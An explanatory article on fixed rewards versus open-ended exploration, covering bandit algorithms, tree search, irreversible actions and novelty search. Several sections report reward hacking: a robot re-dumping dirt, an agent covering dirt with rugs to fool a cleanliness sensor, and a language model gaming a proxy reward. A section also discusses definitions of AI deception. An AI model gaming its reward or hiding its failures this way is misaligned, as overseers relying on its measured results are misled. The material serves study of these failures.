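# Fixed rewards and open-ended exploration in AI systems: when each works and when each fails

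## Rewards, goals and exploration: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Designers commonly steer an agent with a single number, the reward. They decide what earns it, and a learning or search procedure then looks for the behaviour that earns the most. A chess program might receive a point for each win. In open-ended exploration, the agent, or the procedure that builds it, looks for results unlike any it has had before, without a set goal. Most systems combine the two, because an agent has to try new things to find out what earns reward and then has to use what it has found.

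### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state, which is its situation as far as it can observe it. It takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Nobody tells the agent the correct action. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where each training example comes with its answer, and describes the further difficulty that the agent's own actions affect which data it will learn from next.

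For example, the owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean house. The robot's state is its position in the house and its dirt sensor reading. It can move in four directions, vacuum, or tip out its bin, and it earns one point for each unit of dirt it collects.

Training aims at the highest return, which is the sum of all the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

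Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer usually picks. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and if γ is close to 1, a reward far in the future counts nearly as much as one now.

Suppose enough dust settles in the first room for the robot to collect one unit at every step it stays there. If it leaves, it collects nothing for five steps while it crosses a clean corridor, then three units at every step in the dirtier rooms beyond. With γ = 0.9, staying has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and leaving has a return of about 17.7, so the robot should leave. With γ = 0.5, staying has a return of 2 and leaving about 0.2, so a robot that never crosses the corridor is correctly maximizing the return its designer specified.

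Some agents follow an objective without learning from reward in this way. A planning agent has a model of its world that predicts the next state and reward for any action. It runs many sequences of moves through the model and carries out the one with the highest predicted return. Its choice can depend on how far ahead it searches. With the numbers above and γ = 0.9, a planning robot must look at least ten steps ahead for leaving the first room to have the highest predicted return; at nine steps, staying still has a slightly higher return.

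Evolutionary search selects and alters whole policies. It might let a hundred candidate controllers clean for a day each, keep the ten that collected the most dirt, make slightly altered copies of them, and repeat. No candidate has to learn during its own day. Researchers in the field call the score, here the amount of dirt collected, a fitness function. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) describes its usual role as measuring progress towards an objective. It serves the same purpose as the reward in reinforcement learning and can go wrong in the same ways.

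### Exploration, exploitation and the local optimum

Exploitation means taking the action that looks best based on current knowledge. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain, to learn or find something new. A step used for one can't be used for the other, so while the robot is finding out where the corridor leads, it isn't collecting the dust it already knows about.

Staying in the first room is a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists further away. If the robot goes one step into the corridor and comes back, it loses two steps' worth of dust, and if it goes two steps in, it loses four. Each longer trip loses more, until the robot goes all the way down the corridor. Random moves are unlikely to get it there, because a robot that picks among its six actions at random will make five particular moves in a row about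 once in 7,776 attempts.

Lehman and Stanley describe local optima as dead ends in the search and attribute them to the objective function, which does not necessarily reward the stepping stones to the goal. A stepping stone is an intermediate result that the search needs, whether or not it resembles the goal. The clean corridor is a stepping stone that earns no reward.

### Three ways for the robot to fail

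The robot that never leaves the first room has a sound enough reward, but its search failed. Counting dirt favours the dirtier rooms by 17.7 to 10, and following that count would leave the house cleaner. Looking further ahead would help, as would an added incentive to visit places the robot has not seen.

The robot could also earn points by tipping the dirt from its bin onto the floor and vacuuming it up again, over and over. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) credits this example to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 2010 textbook on artificial intelligence, whose chapter *Intelligent Agents* describes a vacuum cleaner that designers score on the dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. An agent that perfectly maximises that score dumps the dirt and starts over. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal, which is what the designers want. Here the agent maximises the proxy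 without achieving the goal. Gaining high reward in a way that defeats the intended goal is called reward hacking.

The textbook's remedy is to award one point for each clean square at each time step, on the principle that a measure should describe the wanted state of the world rather than the behaviour the designer expects. This is good advice, but it does not fully solve the problem, because the robot still needs a sensor to detect which squares are clean. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may close its eyes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot told to minimise visible clutter, which could push things under tables and into the wrong cabinets.

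A proxy can be inaccurate without doing harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives the exact condition for a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. Hacking is possible when the true reward and the proxy rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders. Suppose cleaning the attic is truly worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 3, while the proxy gives every room one point. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, although the kitchen is truly worth more, by 3 to 2.5. If the kitchen were worth only 2, the proxy would still be inaccurate, but it would rank these two options correctly.

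The last failure, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation, can happen even with a good reward and a successful search. Suppose that in every training house the dirt was in the kitchen. "Find the dirt" and "go to the kitchen" then earned the same points, so the robot may have learned the second. In a new house with a muddy hall and a spotless kitchen, it would drive competently to the kitchen and stay there.

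This failure is easy to confuse with one caused by a reward that leaves something out. In *Inverse Reward Design*, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching its target and for preferring dirt paths to grass, but never thinks of lava. The robot later drives through lava in a new place, where the reward is wrong because it has no penalty for lava. The kitchen robot's reward, points for dirt, is still right in the new house. If the robot were still learning from that reward, it would learn to go to the hall.

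Two readings taken during training, the reward and the actual state of the house, are enough to tell the robots apart:

| What the robot does | Reward in training | House in training | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the first room | Low | Mostly dirty | A wider search |
| Tips out dirt and collects it again | High | Dirty | A better reward |
| Heads for the kitchen | High | Clean | More varied training houses |

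A score is "low" relative to what another policy could have earned, so a designer who has never seen that policy may mistake a low score for a good one. The kitchen robot's failure is even harder to notice, because nothing looks wrong until the house changes.

The remedy for one failure does not fix the other. A better reward would do little for the kitchen robot, whose points were already correct. More exploration could help the robot in the first room but make the tipping worse. Suppose that tipping out the bin and re-collecting its contents earns four units a step on average, for a return of about 40. A robot that explores a little finds the first room, with a return of 10. One that explores more finds the dirty rooms, with a return of 17.7, which is the result the owner wants. One that explores still more finds the bin trick, because a search for higher reward does not distinguish between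 reward from cleaning and reward from tipping out the bin.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a small version of this problem. The world is a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or throw a rug over it, and its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty. After 500 training episodes, the agent scored 23 of a possible 24 on the sensor, but it had covered two patches and delivered none to the bin. Throwing the rug takes one action, while delivery takes a sequence (walk to the dirt, pick it up, walk to the bin, drop it), so random exploration finds hiding dirt far more easily than cleaning it. However, Osei did not vary the amount of exploration, so the claim that more exploration makes hacking worse rests on the reasoning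 above.

Osei's repair shows two of the failures occurring in one agent. Osei corrected the reward by adding a penalty for covering dirt or for still holding undelivered dirt at the end. The agent also needed recorded examples of honest cleaning, because it was unlikely to find the delivery route by itself. An earlier version stored those examples in the same fixed-size buffer as the agent's own experience. Once the buffer was full, new experience overwrote them, and performance fell back towards the original agent's level. With both the penalty and the examples in place, the agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four patches. Osei tested only a single fixed layout, so the result shows that the failures can combine but gives little evidence of how often they do.

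### Two meanings of "deceptive"

Researchers use the word "deceptive" in two unrelated senses. In evolutionary computation, it describes a problem or an objective. David Goldberg's original 1987 definition covered cases where small genetic building blocks don't produce the best solution when the search combines them. Lehman and Stanley more loosely call a problem deceptive if a sensible evolutionary algorithm that follows its fitness function will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their example is the woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but tightens the trap, and escaping requires first pushing them together.

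In AI safety, the survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. An earlier definition by Park and colleagues, which Shkolnikov (2026) discusses in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, is systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. It does not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. Shkolnikov argues for a stricter definition, in which the output must misrepresent what the system knows, and the system must intend both to mislead and to achieve some objective by misleading. The argument uses the example of a machine whose output depends on two coin flips. One decides whether it prints that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it prints that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine prints that it will make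 the trade and hide it from the user, even though the coin flips are not aimed at misleading anyone.

Using separate terms avoids confusion. A misleading objective is a measure of progress that, when improved, leads the search away from the goal. Deceptive behaviour means that an agent gives people a false picture of what it did or will do, whether or not anyone can prove intent. The robot in the first room has a misleading objective but deceives no one. Osei's agent, with its rugs, would give a false picture to anyone who relied on the sensor, though Shkolnikov's standard requires evidence of intent to call that deceit.

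### Language models as agents with rewards

Dharna and colleagues describe how developers first train a large language model on huge amounts of internet text and then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the model is the policy. For many tasks the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is correct, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

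Exploration in this setting is fairly basic. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), it comes mainly from the randomness with which the model samples its next token, and the chance of finding a correct solution falls exponentially as the reasoning gets longer. For example, if a proof takes twenty steps, is rewarded only at the end, and the model gets each step right 80% of the time, about one attempt in ninety earns any reward.

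Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on small grid puzzles with two scores, a visible reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, the agent is meant to drive laps around a track and earns reward on certain tiles. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single tile. Çağatan and Zhao class this as reward hacking, but judging by the scores, it seems closer to what the robot in the first room did. GPT-5-mini did poorly even on the visible reward, averaging about 9, against about 24 for a version of the Chinese model Qwen3 that drove proper laps. A puzzle about watering tomatoes is a clearer case of a bad proxy, since GPT-5-mini averaged about 13 on the visible reward and 3 on the hidden one.

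They also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. That reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to too little exploration, because the models were competent enough at the start to find a decent strategy quickly and settled on it before coming across a safer one. If that is right, more exploration could reduce hacking rather than worsen it wherever the intended behaviour also earns a high reward. But neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a training bonus for keeping the model's choices random solved the problem, so no remedy has yet confirmed the explanation.

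## How an agent with a fixed reward decides when to explore

An agent that maximises a fixed reward often has reason to explore, because what it learns from one action can raise the reward it earns later. Suppose it has a known option that gives one point 60% of the time and an untried option whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The untried option succeeds half the time on average, so an agent with one try left should take the known option.

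With more tries left, the agent can test the new option once, keep it if the test succeeds, and otherwise go back to the known option. The test costs a tenth of a point on average, since it replaces a 60% chance with a 50% one. If the test succeeds, the new option's expected success rate rises to 2/3, because options with high success rates are more likely to pass. After the test, the agent therefore expects ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.6 = 19/30 of a point per try, against 18/30 from the known option alone. Over T tries, including the test, the expected gain is

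(T − 1)/30 − 1/10 = T/30 − 4/30

The test is worthwhile when more than four tries remain, and it adds 3.2 points when 100 remain. The agent needs no separate instruction to explore.

A discount factor works much like a limit on tries. If the agent can go on forever but discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, this test is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.75. A designer who sets γ therefore also sets how much the agent explores.

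### Regret and three simple rules

Researchers call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after "one-armed bandit," an old nickname for a slot machine. The agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and its choices do not change the options. The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected reward an agent loses by not taking the best option every time. Regret is the sum of each option's contribution, which is the gap Δ between its average payoff and the best one, multiplied by the expected number of times the agent chooses it. If the new option really succeeds 80% of the time, an agent that never tries it has a regret of 0.2 per choice, or 20 after 100 choices.

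A greedy agent always takes the option with the highest estimated payoff, so it can get stuck on an inferior one. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, describe three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. An agent that starts with two successes from the 70% option will keep choosing it, because its estimate for each untried option is still 50%. With more experience, its estimate for the chosen option approaches 70%, which is still above 50%, so it never finds out that the other two are better.

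Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent picks an option at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimated reward. The rule is easy to program, but it wastes trials on options that are probably poor. Suppose a website has shown ad A 1,000 times and got 600 clicks, ad B 1,000 times and got 400, and ad C five times and got two. Ad B is almost certainly worse than ad A, while ad C might be better, but when the agent picks at random, it is as likely to show B as C.

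Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for medical trials, directs the exploration better. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's success rate, draws one rate from each distribution, and chooses the option with the highest draw. When each reward is a success or a failure, the agent only has to count each option's successes and failures. In the ad example, Russo and colleagues calculate that the rule would show ad A about 82% of the time, ad C 18% and ad B almost never. These are also the probabilities that each ad is the best one, given the results so far.

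The upper-confidence rule has no randomness. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a version called UCB1, which tries every option once and then always takes the one with the highest score:

score = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here the mean is the option's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and t is the total number of tries. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. At t = 100, an option with 90 tries and a mean of 0.6 scores about 0.92, while an option with 10 tries and a mean of 0.4 scores about 1.36. The agent therefore chooses the option it has tried less. If that option's mean stayed at 0.4, the agent would choose it about 25 times in a row before switching back to the other.

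Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's regret after n tries is at most 8 ln n / Δ for each inferior option, plus a small constant, where Δ is the gap between that option's expected reward and the best option's. Once an inferior option has had 8 ln n / Δ² tries, its bonus is no more than half the gap. UCB1 then chooses it only if an observed average differs from its option's expected reward by at least that option's bonus, and the bonus is large enough to make this rare. The proof requires that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each option's expected reward stay the same whatever has happened before. The options need not be independent of each other.

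Epsilon-greedy choice with a constant ε does worse in the long run because its regret grows in proportion to the number of tries. With two options, a gap of 0.2 and ε = 0.1, it loses at least 0.01 points per try, or 10,000 over a million tries. UCB1 is guaranteed to lose at most about 553 over the same million tries. Over 10,000 tries, however, UCB1's guaranteed maximum loss is 369, while the constant ε loses about 100 once the agent knows which option is best. Auer and colleagues also showed that shrinking ε in proportion to 1/t gives logarithmic regret, but the designer must know roughly how small the gap could be. In their experiments, this version usually did best when well tuned, but quickly got worse when it was not.

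No rule can do much better than logarithmic regret across all such problems. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved this in 1985, and *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) expresses the result as a minimum number of tries. In the long run, an agent that does well on every problem of this kind must try each inferior option at least ln T / KL times, where T is the total number of tries and KL measures how easy it is to tell the option from the best one using data. The agent therefore explores less often over time but never stops exploring. For success rates of 40% and 60%, KL is about 0.08, so the formula gives about 114 tries of the worse option in 10,000.

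This limit is of little use when two options are nearly equal. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) puts the threshold at a gap of around √(K log T / T), measured in units of the noise, for K options and T tries. With two success-or-failure options and 10,000 tries, that is about two percentage points. Below such a gap, the agent may not have enough data to learn which option is better, although it also loses little reward by choosing the worse one.

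### Planning for what the agent will learn

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that neither Thompson sampling nor the upper-confidence family comes from dynamic programming, the standard method for finding an optimal sequence of decisions by working backwards from the end. Thompson sampling would try the new option from the opening example 40% of the time even with one try left, when testing it can only lower the expected reward. UCB1 would also try it at least once, regardless of the deadline.

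The full calculation, called Bayes-adaptive planning, treats the agent's knowledge as part of its state. Each action then produces a reward and changes what the agent knows, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward over all the results it might see. In 1960, Alexander Feldbaum developed a closely related idea in engineering, dual control, for machines that must control a system while learning how it responds.

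In the opening example with four tries left, the test-once rule exactly breaks even. A Bayes-adaptive agent also plans for the case where the new option succeeds and then fails. The new option's expected success rate would then be back at 1/2, so the agent would return to the known option. Being able to switch back raises the expected total from 2.40 to 2.43 points, which makes the test worthwhile.

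The difficulty is the number of possible states of knowledge. With two unknown options and up to 100 tries, there are about 4.6 million combinations of successes and failures, which a computer can handle. With ten options, there are about 3 × 10²². For independent options with discounted rewards, John Gittins found a way to score each option separately, so the agent can choose the one with the highest score. This method does not work when actions also change the agent's situation, such as moving a robot between rooms, which is the usual case in reinforcement learning.

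*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) approximates the full calculation by simulation. Its planner draws one plausible version of the world from the agent's current beliefs, simulates a possible future in it, records the reward and repeats. On a standard maze test, the planner earned about 965 points, against 818 for the best earlier method listed in the paper. The paper proves that the plan approaches the Bayes-optimal one as the number of simulations grows without limit, but the method has no guarantee for a finite number of simulations, as *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) notes. Even a Bayes-optimal plan is optimal only for the beliefs the agent started with, so a wrong starting belief can lead to a bad plan.

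### When the reward is many steps away

Random moves rarely take the cleaning robot down its corridor, and longer sequences are much less likely to happen by chance. In a 20-step chain where the agent must choose one particular direction out of two at every step, random choices succeed in about one in a million episodes (1 in 2²⁰).

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, use a version of this problem to compare exploration methods. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and moves down one row at each step, going left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure worth 1 point or a bomb that costs 1 point, with equal probability. The agent can only reach it by going right at every step, and each step to the right has a small cost. The agent also has to learn which of its two actions means "right" in each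 square. Their formulas give these results for a grid with 20 rows:

| How the agent explores | Expected episodes to learn the best policy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | Infinite |
| Only for information from the next step | Infinite |
| By random variation, as in epsilon-greedy | On the order of a million |
| By assuming the chest holds treasure until it learns otherwise | At most 20 |
| By Thompson sampling, with one draw per episode | At most about 40 |
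| In the best possible way for this grid | 10.5 |

An agent that explores only for immediate information fails because it soon learns what its actions do in the starting square. After that, going right reduces its reward and gives it no new information at the next step. The optimistic agent succeeds because the possible treasure gives it a reason to go right all the way. The Thompson agent draws one plausible world before each episode, and about half of those worlds have treasure in the chest. It must keep the same draw for the whole episode, because if it drew again at each step, it could turn back halfway.

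The best method in the table works only for this grid. For larger problems, Osband and colleagues trained the agent's estimates of future reward on randomly altered copies of its data, so it follows a different plausible estimate in each episode. This takes less computation than full Bayes-adaptive planning, but they do not claim it is optimal. Designers can also add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which changes the reward during training.

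### Tree search and its traps

A planning agent faces the same trade-off inside its own model, where each simulation it spends on one move is a simulation it cannot spend on another. UCT, short for Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees, treats every decision in the model as a bandit problem. It builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps:

1. Start from the current position and, at each position already in the tree, take the move with the highest upper-confidence score.
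2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree.
3. Estimate how good that position is, for example by playing random moves to the end of the game.
4. Add the result to the average of every move on the path, and update the counts.

In a game between two players, each side picks the moves that look best for itself. After many repetitions, the program plays the move that looks best overall. UCT's great success was in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that moves in Go can have hidden long-term effects that a short search misses, and that researchers had found no efficient way to score Go positions. UCT doesn't need such a score, and a program using it was the first to reach master level on a small 9×9 board. AlphaGo later combined a related search with neural networks.

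Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, showed that UCT can also fail badly. A single bandit option's rewards come from the same distribution each time, but in a tree, a move's average reward depends on which later moves the search has tried. If the search has not yet found the good line below a move, the average can be so low that the uncertainty bonus does not make up the difference.

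Their example is a chain of steps where the agent can leave at any point. With 20 steps, leaving at the first step earns a reward of 0.95, leaving at the second earns 0.90, and so on down to 0, while staying to the end earns 1. The early rewards are a misleading objective, because each step towards the best result lowers the reward for leaving. UCT keeps returning to the early exits. It eventually reaches the end, and its regret is logarithmic in the very long run, but the time this takes grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the chain.

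In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected an oversight in the original proofs and extended the result to the selection rule in AlphaGo and its successors. They assume that the neural network gives both moves equal weight. For a chain of 20 steps and an exploration constant of 4, their formula gives a lower bound of 2²⁵⁶ simulations, or about 10⁷⁷. (The paper prints an even larger number, which does not follow from the formula.) Trying every path once would take about a million. The result does not apply to a search that remembers completed paths and never repeats them.

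A larger bonus near the start of the tree avoids this failure, and Coquelin and Munos proved a much better worst-case guarantee for this version of UCT. However, it splits its early effort almost evenly between the two first moves, even when one leads only to zeros and the other only to ones. Ordinary UCT would quickly favor the move that leads to ones.

In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) looked for similar failures in chess. They define a trap as a position, reached by one bad move, from which the opponent can force a win. A trap's level is the depth of that winning strategy. In 200 grandmaster games, the player could move into a trap of level 5 or less in roughly 12% of the positions after 47 moves (counting both sides' moves). Such traps are very unlikely in Go, where games rarely end suddenly.

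They then gave UCT as much search effort as minimax, the traditional method that checks all moves to a fixed depth. A move into a trap should score close to −1, which means a certain loss. On a board with a level-5 trap, UCT scored the trap move −0.066 and its preferred move −0.056, almost the same. Even when they started the search inside the trap and gave UCT ten times the effort minimax needed, its estimate usually stayed above −0.15 for traps of level 5 or deeper. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time searching promising lines beyond the depth of a level-5 trap. With a level-3 trap, it found the forced loss quickly.

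UCT can still be a reasonable method for chess in some settings. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) reports that UCT consistently beat minimax when neither had game-specific knowledge, and that adding a function to evaluate positions improved UCT considerably. Better evaluation can reduce plain UCT's weakness to traps, but a search guided by averages still risks missing one decisive reply.

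### Actions that the agent cannot undo

An agent acting in the world may not get another try after falling into a trap, whereas an agent planning in a model can start another simulation. Bandit problems leave out this risk because every option always remains available. Much of reinforcement learning theory also leaves it out by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a cleaning robot that might fall down the stairs and break.

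Suppose that, in the opening example, testing the new option also has a probability q of destroying the agent, which then earns nothing more. If the agent survives, the test raises the expected reward of each later try from 18/30 to 19/30. Testing is therefore never worthwhile if q is more than 1/19, or about 5%. This limit holds however many tries remain, because having more tries left increases both the value of the information and the reward the agent loses if it is destroyed.

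*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a much more general result about agents with a guarantee called strong asymptotic optimality. In any environment that a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation. The guarantee doesn't undo earlier mistakes, so an agent stuck in a trap still meets it if nothing it could do there would be any better.

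The theorem also assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent close to the maximum reward forever. Under these conditions, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed course of action would cause the event with at least a certain probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They accept that the word would not fit a chess program, which never had that ability, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose it only by losing many other abilities too.

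The proof relies on the fact that the agent can never rule out an unexpectedly good outcome. If it has tried a dangerous action ten times, there is still a possible environment that matches everything it has seen but in which the eleventh try leads to maximum reward forever. An agent with the guarantee must do well in that environment too, so it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later try. If each try carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue.

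Researchers have designed theoretical agents with this kind of guarantee. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more. A version of Thompson sampling has a weaker guarantee, in which the agent approaches the best possible reward only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker theorem for such agents, that the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

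The theorem shows that in a world where destruction stays possible, a designer cannot promise both that an agent will eventually learn to act optimally in every environment and that it will survive with its abilities intact. More intelligence or better exploration would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the guarantee of eventual optimality itself. The theorem does not establish when disaster would occur, and it does not apply to agents without that guarantee, including those in practical use.

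One alternative is to let the agent stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a safe action that always gives a reward of ½ and an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown time, possibly never, and 1 after that. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayesian agent should try the uncertain action early. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is so small that further tests are not worth the lost reward. The agent may miss something better, but it stops for the same reason that it would not test a new option with only a few tries left. Stopping protects the agent from danger only if its beliefs give the danger enough weight.

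An agent can also leave exploration to a mentor who knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor, perhaps a human, when it expects to learn enough from watching. They proved that, for agents that do not look too far ahead, Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulation with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the agents with the stronger guarantee. The designer gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy and needs a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster while exploring.

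## When measuring progress towards a goal leads the search away from it

Most of the exploration methods described so far rely on a fixed reward to decide which discoveries to keep. This can go wrong when designers reward partial progress, as they often must if the goal is too remote to reach by chance. If the score rises along a route that stops short of the goal, a search that keeps its highest-scoring results will discard the ones that would lead to the goal. The chain of exits that defeats UCT has this structure.

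### What makes an objective misleading

Goldberg's original definition concerns how a search combines parts of solutions, and three switches are enough to illustrate it. Suppose the score is 0.9 with every switch off, 0.8 with one on, 0 with two on and 1 with all three on. If the other two switches are set at random, the average score is 0.625 with a given switch off and 0.45 with it on. For any two switches, the average is 0.85 with both off and 0.5 with both on. An algorithm that combines the parts with the highest average scores therefore ends with all three switches off, although all three on would score higher.

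The looser definition that Lehman and Stanley use covers many more cases. But it depends on whether a search succeeds in a reasonable time, so the same objective can be misleading for one algorithm and harmless for another. It also includes objectives that are merely flat and give the search no direction. They mention a more direct test, which Jones and Forrest proposed in 1995, that measures how closely the score tracks the real distance to the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance can track it very badly, because a robot at the end of a blind alley may be one metre from the goal but have to drive thirty metres to get there.

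The problem in this example is the measure of progress, not the goal. A designer with a map could measure distance along the corridors instead. A designer who knew the intermediate steps could also reward them one at a time, as a series of easier tasks. Lehman and Stanley's argument is about problems where nobody has the map or knows the steps.

### How novelty search works

Their answer was to stop scoring progress. Novelty search, which they first described in 2008, rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones:

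1. Run each candidate and describe what it did as a point, which is a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, the point can be the position where it stops.
2. Score the point by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, counting both the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours.
3. If the score is above a threshold, add the point to the archive.
4. Let the highest-scoring candidates reproduce, with small random changes, and start again.

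The program also checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only to know when to stop. The score in step 2 is

novelty(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

where x is the new behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. The designer chooses k by experiment and also decides how to measure distance. In the maze it is the squared straight-line distance between stopping points.

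Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A robot that stops at (1, 1) has two neighbours at a squared distance of 1, so its novelty is 1. A robot that stops at (4, 0) has neighbours at squared distances of 9 and 16, so its novelty is 12.5. It is therefore far more likely to reproduce. The goal's location does not affect either score.

Novelty search has much less to explore than a search through every policy, because there are far fewer different behaviours than policies. Many different neural networks drive a robot into the same corner, for example, and novelty search treats them all as one behaviour. The archive also reduces the reward for returning to places the search has already covered.

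The order in which novelty search finds behaviours also helps. Lehman and Stanley combined it with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that evolves a network's wiring as well as its connection weights. NEAT starts with very small networks and occasionally adds to them, so simple behaviours tend to come first. A two-legged robot, for example, would begin by finding different ways to fall over. After it had tried those, it could only do something new by staying upright.

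### The maze and walking experiments

In the main 2011 experiment, a simulated robot had to drive from a starting point to a goal within a time limit. Six sensors measured the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four showed roughly where the goal was. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three scoring rules, keeping all other settings the same: the novelty of the robot's final position, the closeness of that position to the goal, and a random number. The medium maze had dead ends near the goal. In the hard maze, the robot had to pass through areas with much worse distance scores before reaching the goal.

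| | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average evaluations needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, runs solved | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, choosing parents by their distance score worked no better than choosing them at random. Robots selected by distance gathered in the dead ends closest to the goal, while those under novelty search spread across the whole maze. Novelty search also solved the medium maze with smaller networks, which had about 25 connections on average, compared with 67 for the distance score.

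The last row shows a limit of novelty search. With two outer walls gone, a robot could drive off into empty space, where every slightly different heading ends somewhere new. The search could collect these endpoints forever without exploring the maze. Lehman and Stanley concluded that novelty search needs a problem that restricts the possible behaviours, as walls or the laws of physics do. They also noted that the distance score did no better in the open maze, so the failure of novelty search there is not in itself a reason to go back to the objective.

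In the second, harder experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its only inputs were two sensors that registered whether each foot was touching the ground. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when the score was distance walked. The best robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with the distance score. More than 40% of the distance-scored runs settled on policies that took fewer than four steps, probably because early attempts at a rhythmic walk tend to end in a fall and score badly.

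This comparison is less clean than the one in the maze. The novelty score used the robot's position at every second, while the distance score used only its final position. Novelty was also closely related to distance, because the novelty score was based on squared displacements from the starting point. A robot that walked further than all earlier robots was far from every earlier point, so walking a long way was one of the surest ways to be novel.

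### What the designer still has to choose

Novelty search needs no measure of progress, but the designer must decide which differences in behavior count. A designer who describes a maze robot by where it stops is using the knowledge that location matters and the route does not. If the designer had described robots by how often they turned, the search would have rewarded new patterns of turning, regardless of where the robots ended up.

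Lehman and Stanley tested how precise this choice has to be and found that it doesn't have to be very precise. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times during each run instead of once, each behaviour became a point in 400 dimensions, but the search still solved the hard maze about as quickly. They also divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots in the same square as identical. Even the worst case, a four-by-four grid, made the search only about three times slower.

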